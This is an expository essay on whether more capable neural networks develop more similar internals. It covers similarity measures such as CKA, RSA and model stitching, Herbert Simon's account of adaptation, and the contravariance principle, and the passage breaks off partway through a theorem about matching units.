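# Whether greater capability makes a neural network's internals more determined by its task

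## What a network's internals are and how two networks are compared

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training tunes these settings until the function does a job well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Two networks can be equally good at the same job and still differ inside. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience disagree about how much they differ and whether the differences shrink as networks become more capable. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, named the two extremes. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every well-performing network has internals that are incompatible with those of every other network. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike, all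 successful networks end up with roughly the same internals.

Neither picture means much until one says what the internals are, and what would count as two networks having the same ones.

### What is inside a trained network

The basic component is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and its own constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice of function, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer's activations are the output. A layer's activations for a given input form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the layer's representation of that input. A layer with 512 units assigns each photograph a point in a 512-dimensional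 space, where pictures of cats might be close to pictures of dogs and far from pictures of cars.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into making a neural network: an architecture (how many layers and units it has, and how they connect), data, an objective, and a learning rule. The objective is a formula for how badly the network does on the data, and its value is called the loss. The learning rule changes all the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The data and objective together make up the network's task. Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the data in random order, and a single number, the seed, determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same architecture and task but finish with different weights.

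An experimenter can record every weight and activation in both networks. Deciding which of the recorded differences matter is harder, and the answer depends on the level of detail at which the networks are compared.

The finest level at which two networks can be compared is their weights. The next is single units, or more generally features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one property. A comparison at this level might check whether both networks have something that responds to curves or to wheels. The third level is the geometry of the representation, meaning how close or far apart different inputs lie, whatever the individual units are doing. The last level is the algorithm, the steps that lead from input to output. For example, one program might add two long numbers column by column, carrying as it goes, while another might look up memorized sums of whole chunks.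 Both programs give the same answers, and a network could in principle work either way.

Two networks with the same architecture and identical weights are identical at every level. Inferences in the other direction are much less safe, even between geometry and output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) describes small networks that compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated geometries, and others that compute different functions with highly correlated geometries.

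### The same up to what?

Swapping two units in a middle layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the network's list of weights but leaves its output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this and many similar changes. These include doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights, and flipping the signs of all of these for a unit whose nonlinearity is symmetric about the origin. Reordering alone gives a layer of ten units 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and practical layers have hundreds or thousands of units.

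Two networks should therefore be compared by checking whether some reordering of one network's units brings its weights into line with the other's, rather than whether their weights are identical. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents algorithms that search for such a reordering. For two independently trained image networks, they found one after which the loss did not rise along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The paper also gives a counterexample, so this does not hold for all networks.

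The same issue arises with representations. Suppose three networks each have a layer with only two units, so that each network's representations of a cat, a dog and a car can be plotted as points on a sheet of paper.

| Picture | Network A | Network B (A with units swapped) | Network C (A rotated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (3, 4) |
| Dog | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (6, 8) |
| Car | (20, 10) | (10, 20) | (4, 22) |

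The second unit in network A is a car detector, active for the car and silent for the cat and the dog. Network B has the same detector as its first unit. Network C comes from turning the whole sheet by about 53 degrees, and it has no car detector because both of its units respond to all three pictures. The distances between the pictures are the same in all three networks: 5 from cat to dog, about 14.1 from dog to car, and about 18.0 from cat to car. Someone who compares single units will therefore conclude that A matches B and differs from C, but will find no difference among the three when comparing geometry.

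The rotation need not change the network's output, because the next layer's weights can include the opposite rotation. But rotation is possible in fewer places than reordering. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the axes before it is not the same as rotating them after it. Zhao and colleagues find this freedom to rotate in purely linear layers and inside the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

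If the next layer can undo a rotation, it can also undo any other invertible linear map, including ones that stretch and shear, so we have to decide whether those count as a difference. Suppose we make network D from network A by subtracting the second coordinate from the first and then dividing the second by ten. The cat and the dog stay where they were, and the car moves to (10, 1). The next layer can still recover the original coordinates, but the dog's nearest neighbour is now the car.

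Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against scores that ignore all invertible linear maps. They prove that such a score becomes useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs, because it then gives the same result for practically any representation. They also argue that training is sensitive to stretching, and that networks trained from different seeds tend to have the same long and short directions, so a score that ignores stretching misses a real similarity. They propose ignoring only reordering, rotation and uniform rescaling. This seems a sensible default, but people who mainly care about what later layers can extract have some reason to choose differently.

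### Four ways to score similarity

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) catalogue more than thirty scores for comparing representations in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* and find that none is best in general. Most of the evidence on convergence comes from four methods, all of which start by running the same inputs, or matched pairs of inputs, through both networks.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. As Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, it describes a representation by the distances between the responses to every pair of stimuli. One makes that list of distances for each network and computes the correlation between the two lists. No unit in one system needs a partner in the other, which is why the method also works between a network and a brain. With ordinary straight-line distances,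 RSA ignores reordering, rotation and overall scale. If the correlation is a rank correlation, as it often is, RSA also ignores everything about the distances except their order. Networks A and C score 1. Networks A and D score 0.5, because the dog–car distance has dropped from the middle of the list to the bottom. (Some versions measure distance differently, and then a rotation can change the score.)

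Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the score that Kornblith and colleagues put forward. Write one network's activations as a table X with a row for each input and a column for each unit, subtract from every column its average, and do the same for the other network to get Y. In its usual linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

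where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator measures how far the two networks agree about which pairs of inputs are similar, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA ignores reordering, rotation and uniform rescaling, as its inventors intended, so A and C again score 1, while A and D score about 0.50. It does register differences that make no difference to performance. Bansal and colleagues point out that if one tacks a thousand random coordinates onto a representation, CKA falls, although everything useful is still there.

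CKA also depends on the similarity of every pair of inputs, however unrelated. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) uses a more local measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, on the grounds that the precise similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter much. To compute it, one lists each input's k nearest neighbours in each network and finds the fraction of the k that appear on both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

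As a small example, take k = 2 and a single unit in each network, so that five pictures lie along a line. One network puts the cat at 0, the dog at 1, the horse at 3, the car at 10 and the truck at 12. The other swaps the dog and the horse and leaves the rest in place. The cat's two nearest neighbours are the dog and the horse in both networks, so the cat scores 2/2 even though their order has changed. The dog and the horse also score 2/2. The car's neighbours are the truck and the horse in the first network and the truck and the dog in the second, so the car scores 1/2. The truck also scores 1/2. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½) / 5 = 0.8.

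If the vehicles in the second network were moved out to 1,000 and 1,002, the score would still be 0.8, because it depends only on which neighbours are in each list, not on their order or distance. Chance agreement is high with so few pictures. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations of n inputs score k/(n − 1) on average, where k is the number of neighbours compared. That is 0.5 here and about 0.01 for the 10 neighbours among 1,000 images that Huh and colleagues used, whereas the chance level of CKA rises with the width of the layers. Huh and colleagues give a reasonable argument for the local score, but they chose it after their first attempts with CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

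Stitching compares two networks by joining parts of them and testing the result, rather than by comparing distances. Bansal and colleagues freeze two trained networks, take the early layers of one and the late layers of the other, and train a small connecting layer between them. This layer is necessary because even networks that differ only in the order of their units fail when joined directly. The stitching penalty is the loss of the combined network minus the loss of the network that supplied the late layers. It is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8, since a penalty of 3 percent in accuracy means that swapping in the other network's early layers lowers accuracy by that amount. The connecting layer has to be simple, typically a linear map, or it could learn the task by itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the early layers of an untrained network, and the penalty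 was high.

Stitching is unaffected by anything the late layers do not use, such as the thousand random coordinates. With a linear connector, it is also unaffected by the shear that separates A from D. The result can depend on direction, because one network's early layers may work well with another's late layers even if the reverse is not true. A connector can also succeed without matching the two networks' representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that in small image networks a connector could feed a late layer of one network into a much earlier position in another and still reach high accuracy. They suspect that the connector produces a different representation that the receiving layers happen to handle well. A low penalty therefore shows that two networks are compatible, which is a slightly weaker claim than that they are alike.

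None of the four methods directly identifies the algorithm a network uses. To do that, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering an activation or removing a component, and see how the output changes.

### Capability is not size

Capability is how well a network performs and over how wide a range of tasks. Size is the number of weights. Larger networks tend to be more capable, but a large network trained briefly on poor data can do worse than a small one trained well. The amount of data and the breadth of the task are also separate factors. A network that does one narrow task very well is capable in a different sense from one that does a hundred tasks decently.

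Studies often compare networks that differ in several ways at once. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that the ones that solved more tasks were more alike. Seventeen of the 78 are vision transformers, ranging from "tiny" to "giant" and trained with several different objectives. Forty-nine are ResNet-18s, a small, older design, trained on various realistic and synthetic image collections. Eleven are ResNet-50s, nine of them trained on synthetic images, and the last is an untrained network with random weights. Because size, architecture, data and objective all vary across the collection, we cannot tell from this pattern alone which of them is responsible. The measure of capability is also relative. A network "solves" one of 19 classification tasks if it reaches 80 percent of the best result among the 78, so adding a stronger network would raise the threshold.

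In one tighter comparison, Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of the same design but different widths on the same data, and found that the wider ones had more similar representations across random seeds. This separates the effect of size from the effects of data and objective, but not quite from that of capability, since wider networks usually perform better too.

Whether greater capability makes a network's internals more determined by its task is therefore a separate question at each level. As networks that may differ in seed, architecture and size get better at a task, we can ask whether their weights come to match (up to reordering), whether they share the same features, whether they place the same inputs near each other and at the same relative distances, and whether they reach the answer by the same steps. The answer could be yes for neighbourhoods and no for weights, and we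 can conclude little about the other levels from evidence about one unless someone shows how the levels connect.

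## Simon's argument that good adaptation hides the inside, and its two readings

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996) asked how there can be a science of things that people make for a purpose. Unlike a falling stone, a clock or a business firm is the way it is because someone fitted it to its circumstances, and it would have been different in other circumstances. The better the fit, the less an observer can learn from its behaviour about anything except those circumstances.

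Economists had assumed an extreme case in their theories, a perfectly rational "economic man". Simon writes in the preface that this man's behaviour could reveal something of what the environment required of him but "nothing about his own cognitive make-up". For example, if every buyer in a market always takes the cheapest of several identical goods, a record of the purchases shows only which one was cheapest each time.

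### The argument step by step

Simon calls an artifact's substance and organization its inner environment, and the surroundings in which it operates its outer environment. The artifact is the interface between the two, and it serves its purpose if they suit each other. A sundial, for example, is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston, and useless in the Arctic winter. For a trained network, the inner environment is the network's internals and the outer environment is the task.

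This division often lets us predict what a well-adapted system will do without looking inside it. Someone who sees a snowy landscape can guess that most of the animals there are white, knowing little more than that the animals are often hostile to one another, rely on sight and have adapted somehow. Similarly, an economist who knows only that a firm maximizes profit can often work out how it will change its prices in response to a sales tax. In the textbook case, the economist uses elementary calculus to find the output at which the firm's revenue exceeds its costs by the most. The prediction is the same whether the owner found that output by calculus or by trial and error.

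Simon draws the "instant corollary" that quite different inner environments often achieve the same goals in the same surroundings. His examples include birds and airplanes, dolphins and tuna, and weight-driven and battery-driven clocks.

The example closest to a neural network is a device that counts to a thousand. It needs at least a thousand distinct states, a way of staying in each one and a way of moving to the next. A wheel with a notch at every twenty minutes of arc, and a ratchet to turn and hold it, would work, since it has 1,080 notches. Ten electrical switches that represent binary numbers would also work, since they have 1,024 possible settings. The numbers 511 and 512 are adjacent notches on the wheel, but moving between them in binary, from 0111111111 to 1000000000, changes all ten switches. A comparison of representation geometry would therefore show quite different distances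 between the same numbers in the two devices, although they count equally well.

Some of the other examples are weaker evidence of inner variety, because systems made of different materials can still use very similar algorithms. Relays and transistors can run exactly the same program, and a bird and an airplane both stay up by moving an airfoil through a gas. Two artificial networks running on the same chips do not differ in materials at all.

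No system adapts perfectly, and the inside shows where adaptation fails. Simon describes a motor, from a 1919 patent, that drives the moving bed of a planing machine and reverses each time a lug on the bed pushes a lever. As long as the motor keeps up, the pattern of its reversals depends on the distance between the lugs, so someone who recorded it would learn about the lugs rather than the motor. If the motor had to reverse faster than it could, the delay would reveal something about its electrical and mechanical properties. Similarly, a bridge in ordinary use behaves simply as a level surface, and we learn about its materials only when it is overloaded. Even when a system reaches its limit, we learn mainly about the parts that set that limit.

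The book's third chapter, *The Psychology of Thinking*, extends the argument to animals and people. An ant walks home across a beach, climbing a small dune at an angle and going around a pebble. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon attributes the complexity to the beach rather than the ant. Another small creature with a home in the same place might take a very similar path, and so might a robot of the same size with comparable senses and a few rules for slopes and obstacles. Simon grants that an ant's cells are complex, but the details may be largely irrelevant to how it crosses a beach.

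He then proposes the same hypothesis for human thinking, but he prefers to count the contents of a person's memory as part of the outer environment. If we did the same for a neural network, nearly everything it had learned would belong to the outer environment, and the inner environment would be little more than the architecture. The disagreement about whether networks become alike inside is largely about what they have learned, so we have to count the trained weights and representations as part of the inner environment.

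### What the argument says about internals

Simon's argument can be read in two ways. On the irrelevance reading, as capability rises, behaviour can be predicted without knowing the internals, which may still differ from one network to the next. On the convergence reading, the task leaves fewer possible internals as capability rises, so capable networks become alike inside. The Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, is a version of the convergence reading.

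Simon asserts only the irrelevance reading, and his corollary counts against convergence. He repeats the corollary later in the chapter, writing that "ordinarily there will be many functionally equivalent natural systems" that can attain a given goal.

Simon's example of the ship's chronometer suggests the opposite. Eighteenth-century navigators needed a clock that stayed accurate on a rolling and pitching ship so that they could work out their longitude. It had to have what he calls "many delicate properties", some of which made little or no difference to a clock on land. The harder environment ruled out constructions that the easier one allowed, such as the pendulum clock, which can keep good time on a mantelpiece but not on a heaving deck.

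The chronometer illustrates both readings. Its hands show the time whatever the ship is doing, so a sailor who watches them learns nothing about the springs. But a sailor who knows that the clock has kept time across an ocean can infer that something in it compensates for the ship's motion. We can learn this from the clock's success, rather than from a failure as with the overloaded bridge, because we know how hard the task was. This doesn't show that all good chronometers are alike, since several designs might meet the same long list of requirements. The contravariance principle, according to which harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions, therefore needs a separate argument.

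### A formal reconstruction

Information theory gives a precise way to separate the two readings. The reconstruction that follows is not Simon's own.

Suppose that many networks have learned the same task T and we pick one at random. Let I be a description of its internals, at any chosen level of detail, and let B be its behaviour, meaning its outputs on all the task's inputs. If a language model's output is partly random, B can be the probabilities it assigns to words. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n, so picking out one of eight takes 3 bits, or three yes-or-no questions.

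We can describe the internals and the behaviour together in either order, and the total uncertainty has to come out the same:

$$H(I\mid T)+H(B\mid I,T)=H(B\mid T)+H(I\mid B,T)$$

The internals determine the behaviour, so once we know I there is no uncertainty left about B, and the term H(B|I,T) is zero. That leaves

$$H(I\mid T)=H(B\mid T)+H(I\mid B,T)$$

The left side, H(I|T), is our uncertainty about the internals when we know only the task. H(I|B,T) is the average uncertainty that remains after we have watched the network perform. H(B|T) is the difference between the two, so it measures both how much the networks' behaviour varies and how much we learn about their internals by watching.

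Adaptation shrinks H(B|T), the uncertainty about a network's behavior given its task. If every input has one right answer and all the networks give it, H(B|T) is zero and we learn nothing about their internals by watching them, which is Simon's point about economic man. Convergence is the claim that networks that behave alike are also alike inside, or at least become more so as they get better. It concerns H(I|B,T), the uncertainty about the internals given both behavior and task.

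An invented example with counters shows how the terms can change independently. Suppose there are four sound designs: the notched wheel, the ten switches, a transistor circuit, and a set of three ten-digit wheels like an old odometer. There are also four faulty designs, which each skip a different number. In each row of the table, all the designs in use are equally likely.

| Designs in use | Uncertainty about the design, $H(I\mid T)$ | Learned by watching, $H(B\mid T)$ | Still hidden, $H(I\mid B,T)$ |
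|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound, four faulty | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Four sound | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| One sound | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With all eight designs in use, half the counters are faulty, and each fault identifies its design exactly. The other half are sound, which leaves 2 bits unknown about each, so the average is 1 bit. When the faulty designs disappear, there is less variety overall, but the average unknown doubles to 2 bits because the faults were the only clues. The four sound designs behave identically, so watching a counter can't tell us which one we have. For the counters to converge in the sense that matters, some of the sound designs would have to disappear too.

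If the task allowed only one set of internals, it would also allow only one behaviour, so complete convergence would make the irrelevance reading true as well. But the irrelevance reading can be true without complete convergence, as the four sound counters show.

These quantities depend on how we describe the internals. If we describe a network by its raw weights, and every order of its units is equally likely, a layer of ten units adds almost 22 bits to H(I|B,T). Wider layers add more, so larger networks would seem to diverge only because their units can be reordered in more ways.

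They also depend on what we count as behaviour. Simon discusses the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, an addition sum in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A computer could try every possible assignment of digits to letters. A person with pencil and paper could assign digits one letter at a time and abandon each attempt at the first contradiction, which takes a search with 68 branches. A cleverer solver could reason from whichever column is most informative, with hardly any trial and error. All of them will get 526485 + 197485 = 723970, so nobody could tell from the answer which method they used. Simon thinks we might well infer a person's strategy by watching them work, and perhaps some limits of their memory from their mistakes, but probably nothing specific about their neurology. In the formula, recording more of the behaviour, such as timings or intermediate steps,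 moves bits from H(I|B,T) to H(B|T).

Hidden differences can matter later, because two networks that agree on every input in the task may disagree on inputs outside it. H(I|B,T) is an upper limit on our uncertainty about their behaviour on new inputs, since the same internals produce that behaviour. If it is zero, networks that agree on the task also agree on all other inputs, but if it is large, they may or may not.

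### What observations would support each reading

If the irrelevance reading is right, someone who knows the task but has never looked inside the network can forecast its outputs, and the forecasts should become more accurate as the network becomes more capable. Knowing the internals should improve the forecasts less and less. Questions with one right answer are a weak test of this on their own, since the forecaster can just give that answer. A better test would include the network's remaining mistakes, or tasks such as writing a story, where many outputs would be equally good.

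Greater internal similarity among better networks would not be enough to support the convergence reading, because networks that make fewer mistakes also agree more in their outputs, and the internal similarity might reflect only that. A fairer test would compare modestly capable pairs of networks with highly capable pairs, with outputs matching equally closely in every pair, and check whether the internals are more alike in the more capable pairs. The networks in each pair should come from different seeds and preferably different architectures. If highly capable networks with matching outputs still had clearly different internals, that would count against convergence, but the irrelevance reading could still be true.

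### Simon and Anderson on leaving out the inner environment

In the late 1980s John Anderson, a psychologist at Simon's university, Carnegie Mellon, developed a method called rational analysis that comes close to the irrelevance reading. *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis* (Anderson, 1988) assumes that the mind always works to optimize the adaptation of behaviour. The researcher specifies the mind's goals, models its environment, makes minimal assumptions about the resources that computation requires, and derives the optimal behaviour. If experiments do not confirm the predictions, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

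Anderson's main example was memory, which he compared to a library's retrieval system. An ideal system would go through memories in order of how likely each is to be needed. It would stop when the expected loss from missing a needed memory fell below the expected loss from retrieving a useless one. If a miss is nine times as bad as a useless retrieval, the search should stop when the probability that the next memory is needed drops below one in ten. To estimate how past use predicts future need, Anderson borrowed a statistical model of library loans. From this he derived the power law by which people respond faster with practice, and also the curve of forgetting.

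Anderson treated a finding about recognition in the same way. People who have learned more facts about a lawyer are slower to recognize any one of them. His own earlier theory explained this with a mechanism in which a fixed amount of activation spreads from the concept "lawyer" and divides among the facts attached to it. On the rational account, people are slower because each of n facts has only about a 1/n chance of being the relevant one. In a 1976 experiment, Anderson had varied this probability separately from the number of facts, and recognition speed depended on the probability rather than the number of facts.

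Anderson accepted that the mind might use something like spreading activation. But he thought every proposed architecture of the mind could be configured to compute the optimal behaviour, so behaviour could not show which architecture was the true one. He suggested, somewhat tentatively, that architectures are only notations and that the real theory lies in the assumptions about goals, the world and computational limits. *Is Human Cognition Adaptive?* (Anderson, 1991) likewise derives predictions from the statistics of the environment rather than from an assumed structure of the mind. In the formula's terms, he expected H(B|T) to be small and H(I|B,T) to be large, so his position is an example of irrelevance without convergence.

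Simon objected to Anderson's rational analysis, although his earlier writing about ants and economic man might suggest that he would agree with it. Rupert's *Embodied Functionalism and Inner Complexity* (2016) discusses an apparent inconsistency in Simon's work, which treats behaviour as a function of the task but also emphasises limited inner resources. *Models of Environment* (2016) argues that his method always included both the inner architecture and the constraints of the environment. The second view fits his response to Anderson better. In a 1991 comment on rational analysis, Simon noted that the optimal decision may change if either the goals or the available alternatives change. He set out the wider objection in a lecture the same year, published as *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992).

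Simon says that a gelatin dessert gets its shape from the mold, not from the properties of gelatin. If people were perfectly adaptable, psychologists would need to study only their environments. But we cannot predict what a cook will serve tonight from a book on optimal nutrition. We have to know what is in the refrigerator and which recipes the cook likes. Simon calls such facts side conditions, and includes among them a person's goals, knowledge, known alternatives, and limits of memory and calculation. He argues that a theory's predictions depend on these conditions at least as much as on the assumption of optimality, and that we can find them only by studying behaviour empirically. Once they are right, it is usually enough to assume that people look for a good enough answer.

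Simon's clearest evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks. People in identical circumstances use different strategies, which cannot all be optimal. Some plan the moves in their heads, while others work out each move from the disks in front of them.

Anderson's method provides a partial answer. It takes into account how much computation a behaviour requires, and it treats optimality as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment rather than something evolution guarantees. The library model also helps, because its assumptions about use and ageing came from loan records rather than from experiments on human memory. The freedom to revise the assumptions is less reassuring, because someone who can keep adjusting the assumed goals and environment can make the theory fit many results.

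To some extent the two men were explaining different things. The practice curve describes a broad regularity, and such regularities might follow the statistics of the environment even if individuals use different strategies. Simon wanted to predict what one person would do next, which depends on that person's strategy. He seems right that we cannot infer the strategy from optimality alone.

Some of the side conditions are easier to establish for a trained network than for a person, because the network's developers know its objective and have its training data. They still have to find out what the network learned from the data and where its limits are, which are facts about its inner environment.

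## Why harder tasks might leave fewer internal solutions

Huh and colleagues reason that each extra requirement placed on a neural network rules out some of its possible internal solutions. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, and with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. For example, a photograph of a street and a written description of it both depend on what was in the street. On this view, a network that models enough photographs well will end up representing the things that produced them, and so will a network that models enough text. The two networks should then represent the same things as similar.

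This claim concerns representation geometry, not weights or algorithms. It goes further than the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks are alike, because it also specifies what they represent. Huh and colleagues derive it mathematically for an idealized world in which networks learn which observations tend to occur together. They propose three causes for real networks.

### Three proposed causes of convergence

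The "multitask scaling hypothesis" is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, because each task adds a constraint. Each training example also adds a constraint, as does a broader objective. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet, for instance, involves arithmetic, geography and grammar.

The "capacity hypothesis" is that larger networks are more likely to learn the same representation. If one representation is best, two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. Two large networks can express it, so both should learn it if training works well.

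A large network could also fit the data in its own needlessly complicated way. Huh and colleagues therefore add a "simplicity bias hypothesis" that deep networks tend toward simple fits, and that bigger networks do so more strongly. Developers introduce some of this bias deliberately, for example through weight decay, which penalizes large weights, but some seems to come from training itself.

Huh and colleagues limit the argument to systems that do many tasks well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each might do best with shortcuts that would be useless for other tasks. If so, capability at one narrow task need not make networks' internals converge.

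### More constraints on outputs

The multitask hypothesis starts from the fact that there can't be more networks that can do two tasks than networks that can do the first of them, because every network that can do both can do the first. But the tasks constrain the networks' outputs, and showing that they also constrain the internals requires a further argument.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines this step in networks simple enough to solve exactly. The networks have two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, so the output for an input x is W₂W₁x, and the task constrains only the product of the two weight matrices. The smallest such network, with one hidden unit, could multiply a number by six using weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 0.01 and 600.

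With more hidden units, the second matrix can likewise undo any rotation, stretch or shear that the first one applies. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, as long as the later weights cancel it. Braun and colleagues illustrated this freedom with a network that had learned where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that gave the lowest possible error while the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

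They then trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units to classify handwritten digits, and altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Even using only changes that left the whole input-output function exactly the same, they could replace a geometry that reflected the task with one that did not. Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce such a picture, so these examples show what is possible rather than likely. But they rule out the simple argument that a network's internals must be constrained because its outputs are.

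In the linear networks, adding tasks can constrain the hidden layer, which has to preserve every direction of variation in the inputs that any output depends on. If the outputs together depend on every direction in which the inputs vary, the hidden layer has no irrelevant information to carry, and Braun and colleagues' equations imply that a linear map relates the hidden representations of any two solutions. Adding tasks can therefore make networks alike in the sense that a linear stitching layer would detect, but inputs that are close together in one network may still be far apart in another. The Platonic hypothesis is about which inputs are close together, so a linear map between representations is not enough to support it.

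### More capacity and simpler solutions

Greater capacity alone makes a network's internals less determined. Two large networks may well reach the same best function where two small ones could not, but a large network also has more ways to compute that function. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units, a broad class of function-preserving changes reduces to adding, duplicating and rescaling the units' activities, along with the inverses of these operations. A network with more spare units has more room for all three.

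For example, we could give an image classifier an extra unit that responds to overall brightness but has outgoing weights of zero, so it has no effect on the output. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights by a thousand, brightness will dominate the distances between representations, and two pictures of cats will be far apart if one was taken in daylight and the other at night.

Theiss and colleagues did something similar with networks that compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six different two-unit solutions in two families, and the geometries of the two families were almost uncorrelated. The researchers gave one network a spare unit with no effect on the output, duplicated that unit and rescaled both copies. This made the network's geometry resemble that of the other family without changing what the network computed.

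The argument therefore depends mostly on simplicity. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks can compute the same mapping on the training data with different internals, and offer simplicity as the reason large networks would not. Whether this works depends on what has to be simple. Braun and colleagues considered the solutions with the simplest overall function, meaning that the product W₂W₁ has the smallest entries overall. The elephant is still possible among those solutions. If we instead minimize the sum of the squares of all the individual weights, the training data completely determine the distances between hidden representations. In the times-six example, the squares of the weights add up to 37 for 1 and 6, and to 13 for 2 and 3. The minimum is 12, when both weights are √6 or both are −√6. Theiss and colleagues establish conditions under which a similar minimum-norm rule determines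 the geometry of nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

Braun and colleagues also looked for practical advantages that might lead networks to such solutions. Low error on new data and robustness to input noise were not enough, because networks with arbitrary geometries can have both. Robustness to noise in the weights was enough, but it generally favours a different geometry from the one with the smallest weights. Two networks could therefore each be simple or robust in a reasonable sense and still have different geometries.

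These results make the simplicity hypothesis more plausible than the other two as an explanation of shared geometry, but they don't cover how training finds a solution. The digit network started from small random weights and learned a geometry that reflected the task before Braun and colleagues altered the network. That is encouraging, but it comes from one small network, and the theorems do not show that the simplicity bias gets stronger with network size.

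### The contravariance principle

Huh and colleagues credit the idea behind their multitask hypothesis to the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why networks trained only to recognize objects resembled parts of the visual system. They proposed the contravariance principle, which says that harder tasks have fewer solutions and that any two of those solutions are likely to be more alike. Almost any network can learn to tell two geometric shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. If a brain and a network can both do the harder task, they probably have more in common.

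Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. For example, sorting photographs into a thousand categories is harder than sorting them into about five hundred of those categories. Task A therefore has no more solutions than task B, a principle Cao and Yamins call a tautology.

Harder tasks have fewer solutions by definition, but a smaller set of solutions can be just as varied as a larger one. A stricter test for counters, for instance, might leave only the notched wheel and the transistor circuit, which work in different ways. The definition also doesn't rank most pairs of tasks. Not every good chess player can translate French, and not every translator can play chess, so neither task counts as harder.

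Cao and Yamins propose that a hard enough task requires the right functional parts in the right arrangement. Any two systems that can do the task would then be similar in the ways that matter for doing it, as the fins of unrelated swimming animals are. They present this as a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution. As part of their evidence that object recognition is hard enough, they cite the many approaches that failed before researchers found one that worked. This suggests that solutions are rare among the designs people try, but two rare solutions could still be very different.

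The principle also assumes a fixed range of possible networks. In practice, developers who want a more capable network usually build a bigger one, which widens the range while the harder task narrows it. Cao and Yamins seem aware of this problem, since they remark in a footnote that their approach is probably most efficient when networks are "just large enough to solve the computational task".

### A theorem about matching units

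In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) state the principle mathematically. They compare two networks by the weighted sums entering a layer's units, before the ReLU or other nonlinearity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one network's sums into the other's for every input without losing information. They are strongly aligned if the map only has to reorder and rescale the units. A rotated copy of a layer is weakly but not strongly aligned with the original.

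A ReLU unit is "used" if its sum is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and at least one of its outgoing weights is not zero. Exact duplicates count only once. A unit whose sum is always positive is not used, because its ReLU passes the sum through unchanged and a linear term could replace it. Yamins and Nayebi define the difficulty of a task, written m(ε), as the smallest number of used units that a given layer needs for the network to reach a loss of ε. Unlike Cao and Yamins's definition, this gives every task a number, at least for a fixed architecture, layer and loss. Requiring a lower loss never reduces m(ε).

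Their "weak–strong" theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers. Every used unit in the earlier layer of one network must then have its own partner in the other network, identical except for scale. A network that gets its loss down to ε has at least m(ε) used units in that layer, so if the layer has d units altogether,

$$\text{AxisAlign}\;\ge\;\frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}$$

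where AxisAlign is the fraction of the layer's units that have an exact partner.

The proof depends on the kink in the ReLU function at zero. Suppose the first network's layer has two units with sums p and q. The second network's layer is the first rotated by 45 degrees, so its units have sums (p + q)/√2 and (q − p)/√2. Suppose also that q stays at 1 while p rises steadily from −1 to 1.

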